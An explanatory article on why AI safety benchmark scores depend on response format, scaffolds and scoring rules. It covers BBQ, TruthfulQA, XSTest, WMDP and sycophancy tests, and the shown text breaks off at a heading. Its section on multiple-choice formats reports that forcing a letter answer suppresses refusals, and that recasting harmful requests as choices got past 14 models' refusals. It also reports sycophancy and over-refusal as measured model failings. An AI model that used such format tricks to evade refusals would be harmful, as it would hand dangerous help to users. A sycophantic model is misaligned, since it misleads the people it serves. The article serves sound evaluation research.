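# Limits of safety benchmarks that use one response format and few model families, and how to choose representative test configurations

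## What a safety benchmark score depends on

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that developers and outside testers use to estimate how often an AI model behaves safely. Most test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Benchmarks differ in what they count as safe, which can mean not relying on a stereotype or refusing to help with a crime. Developers publish the scores in model cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Companies and governments use the scores when deciding whether a model is fit for some purpose.

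A score describes a model under the conditions of one test. Many of those conditions are easy to overlook, and changing them can change the score a great deal.

### From one item to a score

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. The following invented item imitates the test of social bias that Parrish, Chen and colleagues published as *BBQ* (2021):

> A retired postman and a college student were both trying to set up the library's new printer. Who could not follow the instructions? (A) The retired postman. (B) The college student. (C) Cannot be determined.

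The passage does not contain the answer, so the correct choice is C. To run the item, the tester's software first sends the model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before the user's message, such as an instruction that might limit the reply to one letter. The software then sends the item, and the model responds, perhaps with a bare "C" or with a paragraph that ends in "C". A short program searches the response for the chosen letter and compares it with the answer key. A match counts as a safe response. The model's measured safety is the number of safe responses divided by the number of items, so a score of 90% on 500 items means 450 safe responses.

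The tester could have done almost every step differently. The full set of conditions is the test configuration, and two competent testers can easily choose different ones:

| Part of the configuration | One tester | Another tester |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and provider | The full model, from its developer | A compressed copy on a rented server |
| Response format | Choose A, B or C | Answer in a sentence |
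| Prompts | No system prompt | A system prompt with safety instructions |
| Scaffold: software around the model that splits tasks, adds prompts, calls it repeatedly or connects it to tools | One direct call | A second call in which the model criticises its first answer |
| Tools | None | Web search and email |
| Retrieval: fetching documents and placing them in the model's input | None | Five pages from a company's files |
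| Settings | Temperature 0, which makes output nearly repeatable | A higher temperature, which makes output more varied |
| Safeguards | Filters on | Filters off |
| Scoring | A program extracts the letter | An LLM judge, a second language model, grades the text |

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), nine countries and the European Union advise outside testers to record the model version, the provider and all settings for prompts, generation and scoring. Without that record, another tester may be unable to reproduce or even interpret the result.

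### How two testers get different scores

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three widely used evaluation packages with the same nominal settings (temperature 0, no worked examples in the prompt, and 300 items per benchmark). The three scores still differed by up to 22.7 percentage points on BBQ and 21.7 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The packages were measuring different things under the same benchmark name. On TruthfulQA, for example, one compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the full text of each answer, while another compared the probabilities of the letters labelling the answers.

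How much the scoring method changes a score depends on the model, so a single correction factor would not work for all models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the answer a model writes out with the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Scores from the two methods differed by 56 points for a Qwen model, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. The Qwen gap came from a prompt template that did not fit the scoring method, which a careful tester might have caught. Three configurations in which the template did fit the scoring method still differed by 2 points.

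Scaffolds have a similar effect on tests of ability. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

Readers of published scores can rarely tell which configuration produced them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results in *Evaluation Cards* and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. When more than one organisation reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. NIST, the American standards agency, opened a draft guide for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which says that consistent practices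 "are only beginning to emerge".

### Four safety tests

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran four safety benchmarks on the February 2026 versions of six leading models and scored 60,112 responses, each from either a direct call or one of three scaffolds. Gringras also ran a smaller experiment comparing multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items.

**BBQ** covers nine kinds of social bias, including age, religion and disability. Its 58,492 items come from 325 handwritten templates, and each passage has an ambiguous and a disambiguated form. The printer item above is ambiguous. The disambiguated version would add a sentence, making B the correct answer: "The student gave up after an hour, while the postman had it printing in five minutes." The ambiguous form tests whether a model fills a gap in the text with a stereotype, and the disambiguated form tests whether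 it follows a stereotype even when the text contradicts it. Each passage also comes with a reversed question ("Who got the printer working?"), because a model might tend to name one group whatever the question. Gringras used 800 items and counted correct answers as safe. A model that always chose "cannot be determined" would get every ambiguous item right and every disambiguated one wrong, so the mix of the two forms affects the score.

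**TruthfulQA**, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, consists of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. An invented example:

> What does a teaspoon in the neck of an open champagne bottle do? (A) It keeps the wine fizzy. (B) It has no noticeable effect.

Lin and colleagues designed the benchmark mainly for full-sentence answers, which human readers graded, and added multiple-choice as a second task. Gringras, like many later testers, used a multiple-choice version. The two tasks reward different behaviour. In the written task, for example, "I have no comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false. An outside checker also disagreed with the benchmark's answer key on 7 of 100 sampled questions.

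**XSTest and OR-Bench** measure whether a model refuses too much or too little. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe prompts that look dangerous on the surface and 200 unsafe ones to set against them. An invented pair:

> How do I shoot a wedding in low light?
>
> How do I shoot a wedding guest?

A good model answers safe prompts and refuses unsafe ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 80,000 prompts made by having a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones. About 1,000 of these form a hard subset, chosen because several leading models of the time refused them, so refusal rates on that subset don't indicate refusal rates in ordinary use. Gringras combined 250 hard prompts from OR-Bench with 125 safe and 125 unsafe prompts from XSTest. A model that answered all of them, including the dangerous requests, would score 75%. The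 system prompt also greatly affects results on this kind of test. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe XSTest prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it.

**Anthropic's model-written sycophancy questions** test whether a model tells users what they want to hear. Each one gives a short biography and an opinion, and then asks the model for its own view:

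> I'm Dana, a cycling instructor, and I think every city should ban private cars from its centre. Should cities do this? (A) Yes. (B) No.

The question has no correct answer, and the tester counts A as sycophantic because it matches Dana's opinion. The topics are philosophy, politics and research on language technology. Some testers report the share of answers that agree with the user and others report the share that do not, so a high score is bad in some papers and good in others. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports the share that agree, using free-text answers and an LLM judge, while *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports the share that do not.

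Gringras also reports the share of answers that do not agree with the user, which was 33.8% across 500 items under direct calls. That figure is probably better compared with the score of a model that ignores the user than with 100%. The political sample in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* contains 159 liberal and 141 conservative users, so a model that always gave the liberal answer would disagree with 141 of the 300 and score 47%.

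Gringras's main study uses four tests, all multiple-choice except the refusal test. A program could therefore score 80.7% of the responses by extracting the answer letter, and an LLM judge graded the rest.

### How sure a score is

Even within one configuration, a score depends partly on chance, because the items are only a sample of the questions a tester could have asked. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the standard way to express this uncertainty. For a share *p* of safe responses on *n* unrelated items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a score of 90% on 500 items, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points and the interval runs from about 87.4% to 92.6%. If the tester drew fresh items many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals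 would contain the true rate for the whole pool of possible questions.

Results on items that share a passage or a template tend to be correlated, so these items provide less information than the same number of independent items. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. BBQ has the same structure, with many items per template. When two configurations use the same items, the tester can compare them item by item, which removes much of the variation caused by differences in item difficulty. If each configuration has a standard error of 1.3 points and their item scores have a correlation of 0.5, this narrows the interval for the difference from about ±3.7 points to about ±2.6.

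A confidence interval of this kind accounts for chance in the choice of items but not for a change of configuration. With 300 unrelated items, the interval extends at most 5.7 points on either side of a score, yet the three packages that Li and colleagues compared gave scores more than 20 points apart.

Testers usually call a difference statistically significant when its 95% interval excludes zero. That is a statement about whether the data can rule out "no difference at all", and it leaves open whether the difference is large enough to matter. For that, a tester needs an equivalence margin: the largest difference that they decide, before seeing the data, to treat as too small to matter. Gringras set it at 2 percentage points in either direction. Two of the results show how far the ideas come apart:

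- ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, changed measured safety by −0.8 points across the four benchmarks, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to −0.2. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is significant. It also lies wholly inside the margin, so the two configurations count as equivalent.
- On a control set of factual questions about AI, open-ended answers scored 1.0 point lower than multiple-choice ones, with an interval from −16 to +15. This difference is not significant. But the data are compatible with a loss of 16 points or a gain of 15, because the comparison used only ten different items.

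The evidence gives more reason to worry about the factual questions than about ReAct, although the significance tests alone suggest the opposite. Gringras describes this as the difference between "no evidence of harm" and "evidence of no harm".

### From the test to real use

People who rely on a benchmark score usually want to know about the model as they or their customers will use it. Their reasoning, which they seldom write out, has three premises:

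1. The model obtained this score in configuration A.
2. People use the model in configuration B.
3. Its safety is the same in A and B.

If all three premises hold, the score applies to real use. A tester can check the first against a good record of the test, and a company can check the second by looking at its own product. The third is an empirical claim about two configurations, so testing only one of them can't establish it. People usually assume it. Gringras notes that most published safety evaluations test a bare model through direct calls, while many products put the model inside a scaffold.

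The premise requires only that the difference between scores be too small to matter. The ReAct result shows that a change of configuration can meet that standard, at least on average across models and benchmarks. Other changes in the same work had larger effects. Changing only the response format and the scoring that goes with it moved most scores by about 5 to 20 points, and one of the three scaffolds lowered measured safety by 7.3 points overall. A finding of "no significant difference" between A and B supports the premise only if the confidence interval for the difference fits within a stated margin.

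The test configuration can change which of two models scores as safer, as well as the exact percentages. This matters to buyers, who could choose between products without exact percentages if the ranking were stable. Li and colleagues also scored three small open models under dozens of plausible combinations of prompt template, temperature, worked examples and scoring method. On each of five benchmarks, at least one pair of models switched order depending on the combination. On XSTest, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared.

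## Multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question

A multiple-choice test gives the model a question and a short list of possible answers, and the model names one of them, usually by its letter. An open-ended test gives only the question, and the model answers in its own words. Many items work in both formats. The open-ended version of the invented library item drops the three options and ends with "Who could not follow the instructions?" A model might reply "The passage doesn't say", or "Probably the postman", or with a paragraph about not judging people by their age.

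Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, formally describe the difference between the two formats. A question *Q* has a set of correct answers *A*, which can be very large because people can phrase the same answer in many ways. In an open-ended test, the model sees *Q* and writes a response, and the grader decides whether it belongs to *A*. In a multiple-choice test, the model sees *Q*, one member of *A* and a few wrong answers, and the grader only checks which one it picked. This makes grading trivial, but it also changes the task, because the model has to tell a correct answer from a few wrong ones and never has to produce one.

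In a safety test, the list of options also limits how the model can behave. The invented question from Dana, the cycling instructor who wants to ban cars, allows only yes or no. In free text, a model could agree, disagree, set out both sides or ask which city Dana has in mind.

### How models choose between options

A model can favour an option because of its place in the list. Researchers testing ability rather than safety documented this before 2025, and Gringras cites one study in which reordering the options changed accuracy by 13% to 75% across a set of benchmarks. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave 360 BBQ items about gender to three small open models, with the three options in all six possible orders. The order affected both accuracy and measured bias, and in some cases it reversed the apparent direction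 of the bias on disambiguated passages. A tester who uses only one order can't tell from a single answer whether the model preferred a group or a position.

Models can also answer by elimination. In research that Gringras reviews, models often chose the least wrong option without recognising the right one. On the library item, a model that has learned to avoid negative remarks about the old and the young could reject A and B and choose C without using the passage. The same habit would give the wrong answer on the disambiguated version, in which the student gives up and B is correct.

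The options in a multiple-choice question sometimes contain clues to the answer. WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how to keep such knowledge out of models, always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) had reported 42%. In that paper, Gemma 2B, a small model, answered 172 of the biology questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. When the question was removed from the prompt, leaving only the options, the model still answered 39 of the 172 correctly in every order.

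Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to guess the answer from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge with four options per question, and 83% on a revised version of TruthfulQA with two. TruthfulQA was revised because picking the odd one out worked well on the original. These scores show how much information about the answer the options contain. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model under test won't necessarily use that information when it can also read the question.

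Some ways of inferring an answer from the options alone are legitimate. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a list containing styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the can because it is the only drink, which would give the tester no evidence of its knowledge. Or it could work out that the missing question is probably about recycling and answer that, which takes much of the knowledge the tester wants to measure.

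BBQ also offers the option "cannot be determined", which shows the model that it doesn't have to guess. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that neutral options reduce the number of definite answers, but that the remaining definite answers are still heavily skewed. A high score on ambiguous items might therefore depend on the model seeing that option, in which case scores on those items should fall in free text. They did not fall in either of the two experiments below that allow this comparison.

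### The same 220 items in both formats

Gringras gave 220 items to five of the six models from the main study, leaving out Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every item in multiple-choice and open-ended form. In each format, it answered once through a direct call and once through a scaffold that sent the full question to three calls and combined their answers in a fourth, for a total of 4,400 responses across all models. A program scored the multiple-choice answers by extracting the letter, and an LLM judge with separate instructions for each benchmark scored the open-ended ones. Gringras fixed the design before collecting the data but calls the experiment exploratory because the main study's results prompted it.

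The scaffold made almost no difference to the totals. In multiple choice, direct and scaffolded calls each produced 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100. In open-ended form, they produced 843 and 837. The two formats differed much more:

| Benchmark | Items | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
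| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Factual recall (control) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (control) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

All five models scored between 7 and 11 points higher on MMLU in multiple choice than in the open-ended version, as one would expect if recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. Part of the gap arose because three of the 50 questions referred to options that the open-ended version no longer showed. Without those three, the gap under direct calls fell from 8.8 points to 6.0.

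Scores on the three safety benchmarks were higher in the open-ended format than in multiple choice. Errors on BBQ fell from 34 in 600 multiple-choice responses to 5 in 600 open-ended ones. Most of the improvement came from the disambiguated items, where the score rose from 91.1% to 99.3%. The open-ended score was also about 2 points higher on the ambiguous items, where the visible "cannot be determined" option should have helped multiple-choice scores most.

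The differences also varied a good deal between models:

| Model | Sycophancy: multiple-choice | Sycophancy: open-ended | Difference | BBQ: multiple-choice | BBQ: open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 | 96.7% | 100.0% | +3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 | 90.0% | 99.2% | +9.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 | 94.2% | 97.5% | +3.3 |
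| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 | 95.0% | 99.2% | +4.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 | 95.8% | 100.0% | +4.2 |

The sycophancy columns show the share of answers that do not simply agree with the user. GPT-5.2 leads by 15 points in multiple choice, and Opus 4.6 leads by 15 points in open-ended form. A buyer who cared about sycophancy would choose a different model depending on which column the developer published.

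On BBQ, the gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 6.7 points in multiple choice to 2.5 in open-ended form. GPT-5.2 looks noticeably more biased than DeepSeek in the first format and almost identical to it in the second. The multiple-choice version may exaggerate the differences between models, or the open-ended version may be too easy to reveal them, and the scores alone don't show which.

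Some of these gaps rest on very few items. The TruthfulQA gap is 17 responses out of 300, and each item contributes ten responses per format, so two items on which every model switched from wrong to right would more than account for it. The factual recall comparison, which has a very wide confidence interval, has only ten items. The sycophancy gap is better supported, since at least 14 of the 70 items would be needed to produce it, but GPT-5.2's gap of 2.9 points is only four responses out of 140.

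A blog post about an earlier version of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave a BBQ gap of 16.2 points, based on a multiple-choice score of 83.0% and the same open-ended score as now. The October 2026 revision replaces the gap and the multiple-choice score.

### Did the format change the models' behaviour?

The blog post described the BBQ result with the phrase "Same questions, same models," but the scorer changed along with the response format. The difference in scores therefore doesn't by itself show that the format changed what the models did. If the judge accepted answers that a strict answer key would reject, open-ended scores would rise even if the models behaved no differently.

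The post replied to this objection that a lenient judge should also have raised the scores on the two knowledge controls, which fell or stayed flat. But the judge had different instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been strict about exam answers and lenient about opinions. The controls also changed format. If the open-ended version of MMLU was 15 points harder and a lenient judge added back 6, the result would be the same drop of about 9 points. The October revision drops the argument, and Gringras now describes the gaps as differences between whole test procedures.

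To separate the two causes, a tester would cross the two formats with the two scorers. For sycophancy, the experiment filled two of the four cells:

| | Answer key | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice responses | 33.7% | not measured |
| Open-ended responses | not measured | 53.3% |

Write *S*(format, scorer) for the score in each cell. The observed gap then splits into two parts:

*S*(open, judge) − *S*(choice, key) = [*S*(open, key) − *S*(choice, key)] + [*S*(open, judge) − *S*(open, key)]

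The first bracket is the effect of changing the format while keeping the same answer key. The second is the effect of replacing the key with a judge that scores free text. The format would account for 16.3 of the 19.6 points if *S*(open, key) were 50%, but only 3.3 if it were 37%.

To measure *S*(open, key), people who don't know which model wrote each free-text answer could mark it as matching option A, option B or neither, and a program could then apply the key. The other missing cell is easier to fill, because the judge could grade the saved multiple-choice responses without any new calls to the models, but it would be less informative, since a bare letter leaves little room for lenient grading. Asking the models to explain their choice before giving a letter would make it more informative, although this changes the task a little.

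Open-ended answers that match neither option are hard to score. "It depends on the city" is a reasonable reply to Dana. A tester who counts it as resisting Dana's opinion will report a higher open-ended score than one who leaves it out. This problem doesn't arise in multiple choice, where the model has to take a side. Better measurement cannot resolve it, because the tester first has to decide whether a balanced answer counts as safe.

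Gringras checked the judge in several ways, but none of these checks fills the missing cells. A language model reviewed 30 open-ended BBQ answers and found no undue leniency, but this provides little evidence about sycophancy, where the gap was largest. A second model agreed with 90% of the scores in a sample of 200, but that sample came from the main study. On sycophancy, safe and unsafe answers had almost the same average length, so a preference for longer answers would not explain the gap.

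Switching from one standard procedure to the other moved the sycophancy score by about 20 points. The cause of this shift matters a great deal for judging which score better predicts a model's behaviour in use, but it matters less for comparing published scores, which the shift affects whatever its cause.

### Evidence from other studies

Among the early studies that Gringras reviews, *Fake Alignment* found a substantial gap between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same safety questions, while *SafetyBench* found that multiple-choice scores correlate with safety in free text. These findings are compatible because models can keep roughly the same order while all scoring higher in one format. In *SG-Bench* (2024), most models did worse on tasks that involved judging or choosing than on writing tasks.

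There is now direct evidence that response format affects whether a model refuses. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) put all 3,668 WMDP questions to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In open-ended form, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. In multiple choice, both almost always gave a letter, even on questions they had refused in open-ended form. They got those questions right about as often as the ones they never refused, so they evidently had some of the knowledge they withheld in open-ended form.

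Epifantsev and colleagues then looked for the part of the prompt that caused the difference. They took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple choice, and measured the probability that its response would begin with "I", as in "I cannot". That probability was about 0.5 when the prompt contained the question and all four options, and about 0.05 when they added an instruction to reply with only a letter. Both figures use the same measure, so a change of scorer can't explain the drop. Llama could still refuse when it saw the options, and the letter-only instruction mostly stopped it from doing so.

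They also traced what happened inside Llama. In multiple choice, the model chose a letter within a few of its middle layers, without the gradual build-up towards refusal that they saw in the open-ended form. Disabling the ten components that contributed most to the letter raised the probability of a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05. The effect was small and didn't occur in Qwen, so the evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the behaviour. Both models are also far smaller than the leading ones. In a study they cite, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting harmful requests as a choice between harmful options got past the refusals of 14 models that consistently refused the open-ended versions.

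For bias, Merzlyakova and colleagues came close to supplying the missing open-ended condition. They had a language model assign each free-text answer to one of the item's three original options, then applied the same scoring rule to both formats. Of the three models, Mistral-7B was the most biased on multiple-choice questions and the least biased on open-ended ones.

In one of their items, a girl finds her maths class too easy, a boy is afraid of failing, and the question is who is bad at maths. Gemma-3-12B chose "undetermined" from the options but wrote the correct answer, "The boy", in free text. Mistral-7B chose the boy from the options, but in free text it wrote that the passage did not directly support this. Models abstained more often in free text, which accounts for much of the fall in measured bias. Some of the fall may also come from the labelling model wrongly classifying vague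 answers as "undetermined".

The position of an instruction can also affect results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) tested how often models give in when a user challenges their answer. In the free-text version, moving the request for a concise answer from the challenge to the original question lowered that rate by about 5 points for Llama-3.1-8B and made almost no difference for Qwen3-4B. In multiple choice, moving the format instruction had opposite effects on the two models tested. A comparison between multiple-choice and open-ended versions usually changes several such details at once, including whether the model sees answer options, how long its answer can be and where the instructions appear.

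In all of these experiments, the model gives a fairly direct answer to a question, but people also use models for longer writing. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, turned BBQ passages into openings for stories. They replaced the two people in the second half of each passage with "one" and "the other" and asked the model to continue. GPT-4 then identified which person had taken which role in each story. In English, the ten models wrote neutral stories only 55% to 69% of the time, and all of them wrote more stories that fitted a stereotype than went against it.

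Jin and colleagues found no significant relationship between the models' BBQ bias scores and these results in English, and a slightly negative one in Korean. Ten models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that all open-ended scores measure the same thing. Gringras's models scored 99.2% on short free-text answers to BBQ questions, but that is weak evidence about the stories they would write. One plausible reason is that a direct question about who is bad at maths makes the stereotype obvious, while a request for a story does not.

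### When multiple choice is enough

A program can score tens of thousands of multiple-choice answers at almost no cost, and any laboratory that runs it on the same responses will get the same score. Scoring doesn't require a judge, which could introduce its own bias. The format also works on base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

The cost advantage of multiple choice has shrunk, however. Chandak and colleagues had a second model compare each free-text answer with a reference answer, and found that in practice this cost no more than multiple choice. On a set of maths problems, even a very small comparison model reached an agreement of 0.97 with the true grades, where 1 is perfect agreement. Multiple-choice scores reached 0.26, mostly because models picked correct options for problems they could not solve without seeing the options. The method doesn't work for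 questions about a model's opinions, because these have no reference answer.

Multiple choice suits tests of what a model knows. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, uses WMDP this way. Only one of the four models it compares refused any questions, and that model refused fewer than 2% of them. A low refusal rate is useful in a knowledge test because a refusal would hide what the model knows. However, the scores don't show whether the model would refuse someone who asked for help in plain words.

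Even in a knowledge test, the answer options can contain clues. *Deep Ignorance* left out the WMDP biology questions that three other models could guess from the options alone, which reduced the set from 1,273 to 868. It also used a second version, in which the model rates each possible answer separately without seeing the others. Removing dangerous material from the training data did slightly better in this second version, while circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material, did slightly better in multiple choice. If a developer ran only one version, their choice of safeguard could easily depend on which one they ran.

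The multiple-choice format also suits products that select from fixed options, such as software that sorts complaints into five categories, where an open-ended test would be artificial. Developers can also use a multiple-choice test as a quick check for whether a new version of a model has changed, provided that the rest of the configuration stays the same.

A multiple-choice score alone is not enough for refusals, sycophancy or other behaviour that users encounter as free text. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend pairing multiple-choice safety scores with open-ended ones. A tester could do this on a random sample of the items, present the options in several orders, and have people check some of the judge's decisions. If the models rank differently in the two formats, as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did, the tester should publish both rankings and say which format is closer to the intended use.

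## How scoring rules can create or hide a safety difference

The response format determines what a model writes, and the scoring method determines how a tester turns that text into "safe" or "unsafe". Every scoring method makes mistakes. Their effect on a comparison depends on whether they are equally common on both sides. Let *s* be the true share of safe responses, *m* the share of safe responses that the scorer wrongly marks unsafe, and *f* the share of unsafe responses that it wrongly marks safe. Then:

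measured safety = *s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*

If the scorer's error rates *m* and *f* are the same in configurations A and B, the measured difference is (1 − *m* − *f*) times the true one, so scoring errors shrink a real difference but don't create a false one. With both error rates at 10%, a real difference of 10 points is measured as 8.

If the scorer's error rates differ between configurations, the scores can show a safety difference that doesn't exist. Suppose 80% of responses are safe in both configurations, and the scorer wrongly rejects 2% of safe responses when they are short and 12% when they are long. A scaffold that makes the model write long responses would then seem to lower the safety rate from 78.4% to 70.4%. Scaffolds and response formats often change the length and layout of answers, so this is a practical risk.

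### Extracting the answer letter

A program that scores multiple-choice answers usually first searches for an explicit marker such as "Answer: (C)". If it finds none, it tries a looser pattern, such as any capital letter standing alone. Its typical error is to pick up a letter that the model did not give as its answer.

Gringras ran into this error during a small check of three software packages for building AI agents. The looser pattern accepted any single capital letter from A to Z, so a reply beginning "I can determine that" counted as the answer "I". Replies produced with OpenAI's Agents SDK averaged 765 characters, while those from CrewAI, a rival package, averaged one character and contained no pronouns that could be mistaken for answers. The two packages appeared to be 48 points apart on factual questions about AI. When Gringras limited the pattern to the letters A to E, the gap fell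 to 15 points, and the remaining gap still came from how the replies were formatted. Even with the corrected pattern, a reply that opens with the word "A", such as "A careful reader couldn't tell", could still count as option A.

The main study's program did not have this bug because it accepted only the letters each item offered. Gringras wrote the faulty program later, under more time pressure.

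A scoring program also needs a rule for replies that contain several valid letters. Llama 4 tends to discuss the options before choosing one, even without a scaffold. Taking the last valid answer instead of an earlier one raised its BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0% on the same replies. The rule made little difference to the other models, so a program that took the first letter would have made Llama 4 look far more biased than it was. Taking the last letter fails when a reply gives its answer first and then mentions another option, as in "The answer is (C), because it would be unfair to assume (A)".

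An error in the prompt can look like a scoring result. BBQ stores its answer options separately from the question, and the program that loaded the items for the software check left out the options. The models therefore never saw an "unknown" option, and the share of "unknown" answers was exactly 0% across four models and three packages. This looked like a large increase in bias.

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* describes a similar problem in a joint exercise in late 2024. American, British and Singaporean government institutes ran the same school maths problems on the same model, with the same style of prompt, and got different scores. They traced the difference to how each institute extracted the answers and how long it allowed them to be.

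### Answers that a program cannot read

Sometimes the program finds no valid letter in a response. The tester can count that response as unsafe or leave it out. Medical researchers face a similar choice when patients drop out of a trial, and Gringras borrows their terms "intention-to-treat" for keeping every case and "per-protocol" for excluding the unusable ones.

The choice matters most when a scaffold changes the number of unreadable answers. One of the scaffolds in the main study, map-reduce, splits a question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate call and combines the results. With Opus 4.6, it raised the unreadable share on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 0.3% to 5.7%:

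| Model and scaffold | Unreadable, direct calls | Unreadable, scaffold | Change in safety, counted as unsafe | Change in safety, excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, map-reduce | 0.3% | 5.7% | −14.7 | −10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ReAct | 1.0% | 3.4% | −1.6 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, map-reduce | 3.2% | 1.1% | −23.1 | −25.0 |

Counting unreadable answers as unsafe multiplies the score that excludes them by (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of answers that are unreadable. For Opus 4.6 under map-reduce, this lowers the score from 74.0% to 69.8% (74.0% × 0.943), so about 4 points of the apparent loss come from answers that the program couldn't read. DeepSeek produced fewer unreadable answers under map-reduce than under direct calls, so excluding them makes map-reduce look worse.

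Whether to count unreadable answers as failures or exclude them depends on the purpose of the test. If a product needs an answer letter to work, an unreadable answer is a failure whatever the model meant, but it is poor evidence that the model is biased. Excluding such answers assumes that they would have been safe as often as the readable ones, which may be false if models give unreadable answers most often on the hardest items.

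A tester can avoid that assumption by calculating the lowest and highest possible scores. If every unreadable answer from Opus 4.6 under map-reduce were safe, its score would be 75.5%, and if none were, it would be 69.8%. The corresponding range for direct calls is 84.5% to 84.8%. The loss must therefore be between 9 and 15 points, so the way unreadable answers are scored changes its size but can't eliminate it.

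For Gemini under ReAct, whether the scaffold seems to do harm or good depends on how unreadable answers are scored. Part of the problem was an output limit of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on Gringras's calls through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers. The scoring program could not read 3.0% of the multiple-choice answers that came through OpenRouter, compared with 0.6% of those that came through two Google services. Under ReAct, 11.3% of Gemini's BBQ responses through OpenRouter ended with a call of at least 1,000 tokens, close to the limit.

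Testers choose which answers count as "unreadable". Gringras counted garbled answers as unsafe but excluded 625 empty ones, 519 of which had hit the output limit. A tester who considers an empty reply a failed answer would include those too.

### Searching for words of refusal

Refusal tests such as XSTest have no answer letter. The cheapest way to score them is with a keyword classifier, a program that searches each response for phrases such as "I can't" and "I'm unable to". It labels the response a refusal if it finds one and compliance if it doesn't. Some versions add a partial compliance label for responses that seem to partly refuse and partly comply.

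A scoring rule that searches for a crude list of refusal phrases would count "I can't recommend this highly enough" as a refusal. It would also count a polite refusal as help if the refusal explained the danger at length without using a listed phrase. In Gringras's data, the common error was to label long, explanatory refusals as partial compliance. This kind of error differs between configurations because scaffolds can make models explain themselves more.

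An earlier version of the study used a keyword classifier for its refusal results, which departed from the plan that Gringras had registered before collecting the data. The October revision uses an LLM judge, as planned, and compares the two on five exploratory findings:

| Finding | Keyword classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in refusals of safe requests under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
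| Change in exact agreement on a three-way classification | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Sub-questions whose answers leaked harmful information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Where in the scaffold models refuse | Three distinct types of model | Distinct types only on clear-cut requests |

Of the five findings, only the one on refusals of safe requests is roughly the same under both scoring methods. The keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated the other four. On leakage, it flagged 160 of 407 cases, while the judge flagged 18. A developer who relied on the classifier could have spent months trying to fix leakage that was mostly mislabelling.

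This comparison proves that the findings depend on the scorer. It uses the judge as the standard, so confirming the judge's findings requires separate evidence.

### LLM judges and the limits of agreement

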